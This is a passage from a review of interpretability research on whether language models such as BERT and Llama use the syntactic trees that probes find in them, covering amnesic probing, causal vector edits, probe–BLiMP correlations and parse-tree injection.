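Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two more precise methods. Mean projection finds one direction per label by subtracting the average vector of all other words from the average vector of the words with that label. It then removes all 41 directions at once. LEACE also removes the information in one step, with a mathematical guarantee that no linear classifier can recover it from the data used to fit the method. These are the word-prediction accuracies:

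| Removal method | Visible word, labels removed | Visible word, random directions | Masked word, labels removed | Masked word, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.12 | – | 56.98 | – |
| INLP (Elazar and colleagues) | 7.05 | 12.31 | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| INLP (Dobrzeniecka and colleagues) | 8.74 | 4.67 | 16.96 | 9.24 |
| Mean projection | 79.49 | 93.98 | 44.61 | 56.70 |
| LEACE | 86.82 | 93.71 | 48.20 | 56.54 |

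When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the INLP experiment, random removal did more damage than removing the labels, so INLP provides no reliable evidence that BERT uses the labels. The newer methods do provide reliable evidence, because removing the directions tied to dependency labels lowers masked-word accuracy by about 9 to 12 points, while removing 41 random directions hardly affects word prediction. This drop is much smaller than the 87 points originally reported with INLP.

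A further check was to restore the correct labels and retrain the word-prediction layer, which should bring accuracy back if the removal had destroyed only label information. With visible words, accuracy returned to about 97 per cent after mean projection or LEACE. It reached only 73.78 per cent in the original INLP experiment, which confirms that INLP had removed much more than the labels.

Even the better result doesn't show that BERT uses a tree. Dependency labels are closely tied to word types. For example, a word labelled "determiner" is usually an article such as "the", so deleting the labels may mainly make it harder for BERT to tell what kind of word belongs in a position. Elazar and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed information about coarse parts of speech. Accuracy on masked conjunctions fell from 78 to 4 per cent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34. In some sentences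 BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". A test of whether BERT uses the tree itself would have to remove information about which words are linked while keeping information about word types.

Their results for phrase boundaries clearly show that a probe can extract information the output layer doesn't need. A linear probe identified whether a word began a phrase 85 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. But removing this information from the last layer, with the word visible, slightly improved word prediction, from 94.00 to 94.21 per cent.

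BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed the same information from intermediate layers and masked the word to be predicted, the removal harmed prediction most at layers 5 and 7. So the last layer may contain information about phrase boundaries that BERT has finished using.

Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removing the property. Six is a small sample for a correlation, but *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) also found that syntax probes mostly fail to predict how well models do on grammatical tests.

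Another disadvantage of deletion is that it can only make a property unavailable. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) changed how BERT's vectors encode relative clauses, such as "who ran to the store", while trying to leave everything else intact. This lets researchers check whether BERT's prediction of a verb form changes as grammar requires, instead of just getting worse.

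### Edits to newer models

More recent experiments find that larger language models also use grammatical structure, though not necessarily in the form of a dependency tree. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) examined ambiguous sentences like the one about the dog and the vet, and identified internal features that respond to subjects, objects and the ends of clauses. At the ambiguous noun, the researchers turned the subject features up and the object features off, and adjusted the features for clause endings. This reversed the model's preferred reading, while switching off the same number of random features had no effect.

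Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, asked whether models use the same mechanism in different kinds of sentence. In "I know who the man liked", the object of "liked" has moved earlier as "who", leaving a gap, so the sentence can end after "liked". "I know that the man liked" still needs an object such as "him". "It was the boy that the man liked" has the same sort of gap as the first sentence.

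They worked mainly with Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. Let *s* be a vector from a sentence with a gap and *b* the corresponding vector from a sentence without one. Their edit replaces *b* with

*b + (s · a − b · a) a*,

where *a* is a learned direction of length 1. This copies the component along *a* from one vector to the other and leaves the rest alone. If *a* = (1, 0), *s* = (3, 1) and *b* = (−2, 5), the result is (3, 5). They trained *a* to make the model continue the edited sentence as though it had a gap. A probe's directions, by contrast, come from predicting a parse, so the model may not use them.

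Directions learned from some constructions also worked on others. In single-clause sentences, this transfer was significantly stronger than in two controls, one involving subject–verb agreement and the other transitive and intransitive verbs. This is evidence of a shared grammatical mechanism, though not a fully abstract one. Transfer was weaker when one sentence concerned a person ("who") and the other a thing ("what"), and directions learned from single-clause sentences transferred poorly to sentences with an extra clause.

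The most detailed edits come from McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They approximated the vectors of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as sums of words paired with grammatical roles:

*z ≈ W(Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub> ⊗ r<sub>i</sub>) + c*

Here *f<sub>i</sub>* represents a word, *r<sub>i</sub>* represents its role, and ⊗ combines the two by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. *W* and *c* convert the sum of these pairs into a vector of the right size. Because the pairs are added together, the researchers can subtract one and add another. For example, if the model has read "The economists stopped the polite tourists", subtracting "polite" as an adjective of the object and adding it as an adjective of the subject should make the model behave as if it had read "The polite economists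 stopped the tourists".

The model's output was usually correct for the edited structure. When the task was to put a sentence into the present tense, this happened in 98 per cent of cases where the edit moved an adjective, 89 per cent for prepositional phrases and 96 per cent for relative clauses. The average over 31 kinds of edit, including some in arithmetic, logic and computer code, was 90.3 per cent. In a separate test on two of the language tasks, edits that followed sentence structure worked well, but edits based only on word order did not.

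McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the moved word's vectors. This was much less accurate for changing sentence structure, though it worked almost as well for replacing one word with another. Information about structure therefore seems to be spread over several words' vectors. The structural probe computes each distance from just two words' vectors, so edits made through it may also miss some of this information.

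These edits don't establish that GPT-OSS uses a dependency tree. Roles such as "adjective of the object" came from the researchers' analysis of each task, and the tasks explicitly required the model to transform sentences. When McCoy and colleagues examined how seven language models encode a whole sentence in the vector for its final full stop, word positions gave a much better approximation than roles based on dependency paths. A model can apparently use grammatical structure when a task requires it and still store a sentence mainly as a sequence of words.

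### No direct test on a parser

A search found no published experiment that edits the tree information in a model fine-tuned to parse. The question-answering BERT shows that a fine-tuned model can still use tree information, but it was not trained on parses.

Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) come closer to parser training in *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to transform sentences, for example from "The teacher graded the exams" to "The exams were graded by the teacher". In a separate experiment, they switched off attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct next word fell. Feed-forward blocks accounted for 65 per cent of the total effect and attention heads for 35 per cent.

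This experiment identifies parts of the network that contribute to the task, but not what information they carry. Chen and colleagues also don't compare the results with those for a model without fine-tuning, or make clear whether they switched off parts of the fine-tuned model or the original. Their other results give another reason not to equate separable information with useful information. The vectors for different transformations formed almost perfectly separate groups, but the fine-tuned model struggled to combine the transformations in new ways. When it had to write out both steps of a double transformation, it was exactly right 83 per cent of the time for familiar combinations and only 5 per cent for new ones.

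A direct test would need a task other than parsing. Word prediction would be a natural choice, but parser training changes the vectors without keeping them compatible with BERT's original word-prediction layer. Researchers could instead train one copy of BERT on parsing and word prediction together, and another on word prediction alone with the same sentences. They could then train dropout probes on both copies, edit the vectors of ambiguous sentences towards each of their two trees, and compare how much the edits shift each copy's predictions between "was" and "were".

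If the parser-trained copy had a higher probe score but its word predictions shifted no more than the other copy's, the clearer tree would probably not be contributing to word prediction. A larger shift would suggest that parser training had strengthened the link between the tree and the model's predictions. The edits would need to be similar in size, because reaching the same probe loss might require moving the vectors much further in one copy than the other.

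## Whether probe scores predict grammatical behaviour

Comparing a model's probe score with the grammatical mistakes it makes is an easier test than editing its vectors. If models rely on the trees that probes find in them, the models with the clearest trees should make the fewest mistakes.

The usual English test is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. For a left-to-right model such as GPT-2, the probability of a sentence is the product of each word's probability given the words before it. BERT processes the whole sentence at once, so researchers hide one word piece at a time and add up the log-probabilities BERT gives the hidden pieces.

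### Probe scores and BLiMP accuracy in 32 models

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues made this comparison for 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one process text from left to right, seven process it in both directions like BERT, and four are versions of T5, which combines the two designs. BERT itself isn't among them, and none of the models was trained as a parser.

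They trained three syntactic probes on the Penn Treebank, using trees from an automatic parser. Besides the ordinary structural probe, there was an orthogonal version, which rotates the space and then stretches each dimension separately. The head-word probe picks a head for every word, so it also has to get the direction of each link right. For each model and type of probe, they ran the probe from the best layer on BLiMP's acceptable sentences. They then fitted a straight line through the 32 models:

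*BLiMP accuracy = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × probe score + error*

Some models have better vectors all round, which could raise both scores without the tree playing any part. To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues added a control probe that has nothing to do with syntax. It takes two words with the same part of speech and predicts the distance between their context-free GloVe vectors. These are the results for BLiMP as a whole:

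| Probe | Slope (β<sub>1</sub>) | p | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, at the structural probe's layer | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, at the head-word probe's layer | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

The p-value is the chance of a slope at least this far from zero if the two scores were unrelated, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in BLiMP accuracy that the probe accounts for, corrected for chance. The structural probe accounts for about 5 per cent, hardly more than the control at the same layer, and the only significant predictor in the table is a control.

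Agarwal and colleagues conclude that probing accuracy doesn't predict grammatical performance at all, which is a little too strong for the structural probe. Its slope is 0.13, so 10 more points of UUAS go with 1.3 more points on BLiMP, and the p-value implies a 95 per cent range for the slope of about −0.04 to 0.30. With a 14-point gain in UUAS, like the one Kondratyuk and Straka found, the change on BLiMP could be anything from a loss of half a point to a gain of about four. The data therefore rule out a large effect across models but not a modest one. The 32 models are also not fully independent, because many belong to the same family, such as the four sizes of GPT-2.

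### The exception for anaphor agreement

Agarwal and colleagues also fitted a separate line for each of 13 grammatical phenomena. Here are some of the results for the structural probe, with p-values corrected for the number of tests:

| Phenomenon | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Slope | p | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 0.165 | 0.019 | 0.268 |
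| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | −0.108 | 1.0 | 0.007 |
| Filler–gap | Brett knew what many waiters find. | Brett knew that many waiters find. | −0.028 | 1.0 | −0.033 |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke the unicycle. | Aaron broken the unicycle. | −0.046 | 1.0 | −0.029 |

Anaphor agreement is the only phenomenon with a significant result. The result also appears with the orthogonal probe, but not with the head-word probe. Subject–verb agreement and filler–gap sentences should depend heavily on the tree, yet their slopes are slightly negative.

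The researchers distrust the exception because the control probe, which was designed to be insensitive to syntax, produced one just as strong. Its scores predicted accuracy on irregular forms with a slope of 0.287 and an adjusted R² of 0.299. They argue that a syntactic probe's success at predicting accuracy on one phenomenon out of 13 is weak evidence, because an unrelated probe can do the same.

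One weakness of this argument is that the control probe's success may reflect a real relationship. The control probe measures information about particular words, and choosing between "broke" and "broken" depends partly on knowing the forms of a particular verb. The control also doesn't explain the result for anaphor agreement, where adding it to the regression left the structural probe's slope almost unchanged, at 0.168. A better reason for caution is that "many girls" is the only phrase in the table's example that "themselves" could refer to, so a model can match the two without working out the sentence's structure.

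### Finding the link that matters

UUAS counts every link in a sentence, but usually only one or two links determine which version of the sentence is acceptable. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the verb has to agree with "prints", not "vase". If the probe gets every link right except the one between "prints" and "aggravate", it still scores 83 per cent.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore took four difficult sets of pairs, two on agreement and two on filler–gap sentences, and checked whether the probe found the critical link. They left out sentences in which Universal Dependencies doesn't link the subject to the word that agrees with it. In "have alarmed", for instance, "have" agrees with the subject, but the subject's head is "alarmed". These exclusions reduced the two agreement sets from 1,000 pairs to 236 and 345.

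In three of the four sets, the probe's success on the link matched the model's success on the pair only 40 to 60 per cent of the time in most models. Match rates this low could mean that the two are unrelated, but they can also arise when one task is much easier than the other. Suppose the probe finds the link in 90 per cent of sentences and the model judges 50 per cent of the pairs correctly. Even if the model never judged a pair correctly when the probe missed the link, the two could match in at most 60 per cent of cases. If they were unrelated, they would match in 50 per cent. It would be more informative to compare the model's accuracy when the probe finds the link with its accuracy when the probe misses it.

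The problem may also be in the probe. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes often make mistakes when a phrase separates the subject from the verb, as "of every vase" does here.

The last comparison was within each model. If a clearer tree helps, whole-sentence UUAS should be higher on the pairs that the model judges correctly than on those it gets wrong. This difference was significant in at least five of the 32 models for only 8 of the 67 sets. UUAS includes links that are irrelevant to the judgement, so this test could easily miss a small effect, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a sentence's overall probe score is a good guide to how well the model handles it.

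### Differences between models and changes within one

Even a perfect comparison of 32 models wouldn't settle what happens when one model changes. Write *x* for a model's probe score, *y* for its BLiMP accuracy, *m* for the model and *t* for the stage of training:

*y<sub>m,t</sub> = a<sub>m</sub> + b x<sub>m,t</sub> + e<sub>m,t</sub>*

The term *a<sub>m</sub>* covers everything else about the model that affects BLiMP, such as its size and design. Differences in *a<sub>m</sub>* can hide the effect *b* or create the appearance of one. Comparing a model with its own earlier version removes *a<sub>m</sub>*:

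*Δy = b Δx + Δe*

In a hypothetical example, a left-to-right model's UUAS rises from 75 to 80 and its BLiMP accuracy from 76 to 78, while a two-way model's UUAS rises from 65 to 70 and its BLiMP accuracy from 85 to 87. Both scores rise in each model, but the model with the higher probe score does worse on BLiMP.

The regressions in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* pool left-to-right and two-way models without adjusting for the difference in design, which is a problem. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in models such as BERT and GPT-2, and analysed 134 average BLiMP scores from them. Left-to-right models scored about 9 points lower than two-way models after allowing for the amount of training data.

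A before-and-after comparison avoids this problem but still needs a comparison task, because fine-tuning changes more than the tree.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) show that comparisons over the course of training can disagree with comparisons between trained models. They pretrained BERT-base from scratch with three random seeds and tracked how well its attention heads picked out syntactically linked words. This ability appeared abruptly at about the same point in every run, and accuracy on the BLiMP grammar benchmark began to rise sharply soon afterwards. Yet across models pretrained with different seeds, those with more tree-like attention were not better at grammar.

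One change following another doesn't prove that the first caused the second, so Chen and colleagues intervened in the training. They added a term to BERT's usual loss:

*L = L<sub>words</sub> + λ Σ γ(i, j)*

Here *L<sub>words</sub>* is the loss for predicting hidden words, and *γ(i, j)* is the strongest attention between two linked words *i* and *j*. A positive *λ* penalises this attention and a negative one rewards it. These are the results after 100,000 training steps:

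| Training | Word-prediction loss | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Tree-like attention rewarded | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Tree-like attention penalised | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Penalising tree-like attention throughout training lowered BERT's BLiMP score by 7 points. Rewarding this attention harmed word prediction even more but left the BLiMP score unchanged, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the drop. Tree-like attention therefore seems to matter while BERT is learning grammar.

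The rewarded model is more relevant to parser training, since both use parses to push the network towards a tree. It did no better on BLiMP than ordinary BERT, which suggests that the relationship may level off, with no gain from strengthening the tree further even though losing it hurts. The analogy is loose, because the reward acted on attention weights throughout pretraining, whereas parser training starts from a finished BERT and can change its vectors in any way that improves the parse. More targeted changes can help a finished model. According to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), amplifying a few attention heads in Pythia-1B improved its accuracy on BLiMP's filler–gap pairs.

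### Supplying a language model with parse trees

*Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* reports both probe scores and BLiMP accuracy for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, before and after Gao, Wang and Ding added a side branch that supplies each model with parse trees.

An external parser first divides each sentence into nested phrases. The branch averages the embeddings of the words in each phrase and transforms the result into a phrase vector. At every layer, each word can attend to the phrase vectors for one level of the tree, and the branch adds what it finds to the word's own vector. For a single attention head, the update is roughly

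*h′ = h + α W(g a)*

where *a* is the mix of phrase vectors that the word attends to, *W* converts it to the right form, and *α* is fixed at 0.15. The gate *g* lies between 0 and 1, so the model can learn to ignore the tree where it doesn't help.

Training had three stages. The researchers first trained small LoRA adapters on multiple-choice questions, then trained only the tree branch, and finally trained both together. The models' original weights never changed. For comparison, they also trained a version with adapters but no trees:

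| Version | Qwen, BLiMP | Llama, BLiMP | Qwen, CoLA | Llama, CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.58 | 79.95 | 59.71 | 53.57 |
| Adapters only | 80.87 | 80.70 | 53.31 | 53.68 |
| Adapters and trees | 83.12 | 84.61 | 56.59 | 56.69 |

Both models gained about 4.6 points on BLiMP, but the adapters alone produced half of Qwen's gain and about a sixth of Llama's. A reader who saw only the scores before and after training, without those of the adapter-only version, would have attributed the whole gain to the parse trees.

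Results on CoLA, the grammaticality task, are less consistent. Its scores are correlations multiplied by 100, so 0 means no better than chance. Llama improved by 3 points, while Qwen ended 3 points below its starting score because the trees only partly made up for the damage done by the adapters. The test format may explain some of the disagreement with BLiMP. For CoLA, the researchers asked the model whether a sentence was acceptable, which is a different skill from giving acceptable sentences a higher probability.

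Gao and colleagues take the rise in UUAS in the lower and upper layers as evidence that the trees changed the model's internal geometry in a way that fits its better grammar. But they don't report switching off the tree branch during probing, and they present UUAS as a test of how the layers use the phrase vectors. If the branch was on, the probe may just have recovered the parser's output from the model.

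In "The old dog barked", the phrase "The old dog" is complete once the model reaches "dog", and "dog" can attend to the phrase's vector, which comes from the embeddings of all three words. The vector for "dog" can then contain traces of "The" and "old", the two words that depend on it. Those traces are a strong hint about two of the sentence's three links. The model didn't have to work out either link because the parser had already done so.

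The rise in the upper layers doesn't remove this doubt. The branch supplies phrases one level of the tree per layer, starting at the bottom, and after it reaches the top it supplies only the node for the whole sentence. The upper layers therefore receive little new information about phrases, but they can still contain information the lower layers received.

The BLiMP gains also came from the supplied trees. The second stage of Qwen's training, which trained only the branch, raised BLiMP accuracy from 80.86 to 83.50. Switching off the branch at that point would have restored the earlier model and its score. The third stage retrained the adapters, so the finished model might have kept some benefit without the trees. Showing this would require testing it with the branch off.

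Further tests on Qwen replaced the parser's trees with worse ones. The table also shows accuracy on CLOTH, a set of multiple-choice questions about missing words:

| Trees supplied | BLiMP | CLOTH |
|---|---|---|
| Strong parser | 83.12 | 83.98 |
| Weaker parser | 78.25 | 80.66 |
| Random trees | 74.36 | 70.52 |
| Permuted trees | 60.55 | 52.57 |

These results show that the added parameters alone don't explain the gain, and that the model uses the trees it receives. It did worse on BLiMP with random or permuted trees than the original Qwen did with no trees. Its CLOTH score also fell, so bad trees disrupt the model generally, not just its grammar.

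Some of the BLiMP gain may come from how the parser handles ungrammatical sentences. The parser has to analyse both sentences in a pair, and it may produce an odd tree for one like "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" The model could then learn to give such sentences a lower probability. This wouldn't work for pairs that differ only in a word form, such as "disgust" and "disgusts", because the parser would probably give both sentences the same tree.

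The experiment with Qwen and Llama shows that a model can benefit from being given a correct tree. It is much weaker evidence that training a model to build trees improves its grammar, because a BERT fine-tuned as a parser receives no trees when it processes a new sentence and must compute any tree its vectors encode.

### The wider pattern

Other research has also found a mismatch between probes and behaviour. Graichen and colleagues found that 85 per cent of 147 studies using probes reported recovering syntactic information, with little difference between phenomena. Results in behavioural tests varied widely between phenomena. Median BLiMP accuracy was above 85 per cent for every kind of agreement, but below 75 per cent for several other phenomena, including quantifiers and the restrictions on moving question words. They see this as further evidence that successful probing does not reliably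 measure how well a model represents or uses syntax.

The comparison is suggestive but rough. The review classified each probing study as a success, a failure or mixed, so a probe that barely beat its baseline could count the same as one that was nearly perfect. This would hide any differences between phenomena, whereas the percentages reported for behavioural results preserve them. The 85 per cent may also be too high, as the review acknowledges, because researchers are more likely to publish positive findings.

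BLiMP measures grammatical knowledge imperfectly, because a sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are and how plausible its meaning is. Minimal pairs keep most of this constant, but not all of it. If BLiMP misses some of what a model knows, even an excellent probe would predict BLiMP scores imperfectly.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tried to read grammaticality directly from the vectors of 25 models, without looking for a tree. Their probe averages the vectors of acceptable sentences, does the same for unacceptable ones, and subtracts:

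*θ = μ<sub>acceptable</sub> − μ<sub>unacceptable</sub>*

The probe classifies a new sentence by whether its centred vector points towards *θ* or away from it. Li and Kim trained the probe on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on BLiMP. It succeeded on 13 per cent of the BLiMP sets in the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, and on 94 per cent in one with 14 billion.

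The probe was detecting more than whether a sentence was improbable. When Li and Kim trained it on unlikely grammatical sentences and likely ungrammatical ones, its average accuracy fell by no more than about 3 points in any model.

Li and Kim also used the probe to choose the better sentence in each pair, as BLiMP does with probabilities. Probabilities worked better in small models, by up to 13 points, but the probe was ahead by as much as 7 points in some larger ones. The probe did better on some BLiMP sets in nearly every model, while probabilities did better on others. A model's vectors can therefore sometimes distinguish good sentences from bad ones better than its probabilities do. This difference may explain part of the gap between tree probes and BLiMP, although Li and Kim didn't test tree probes.
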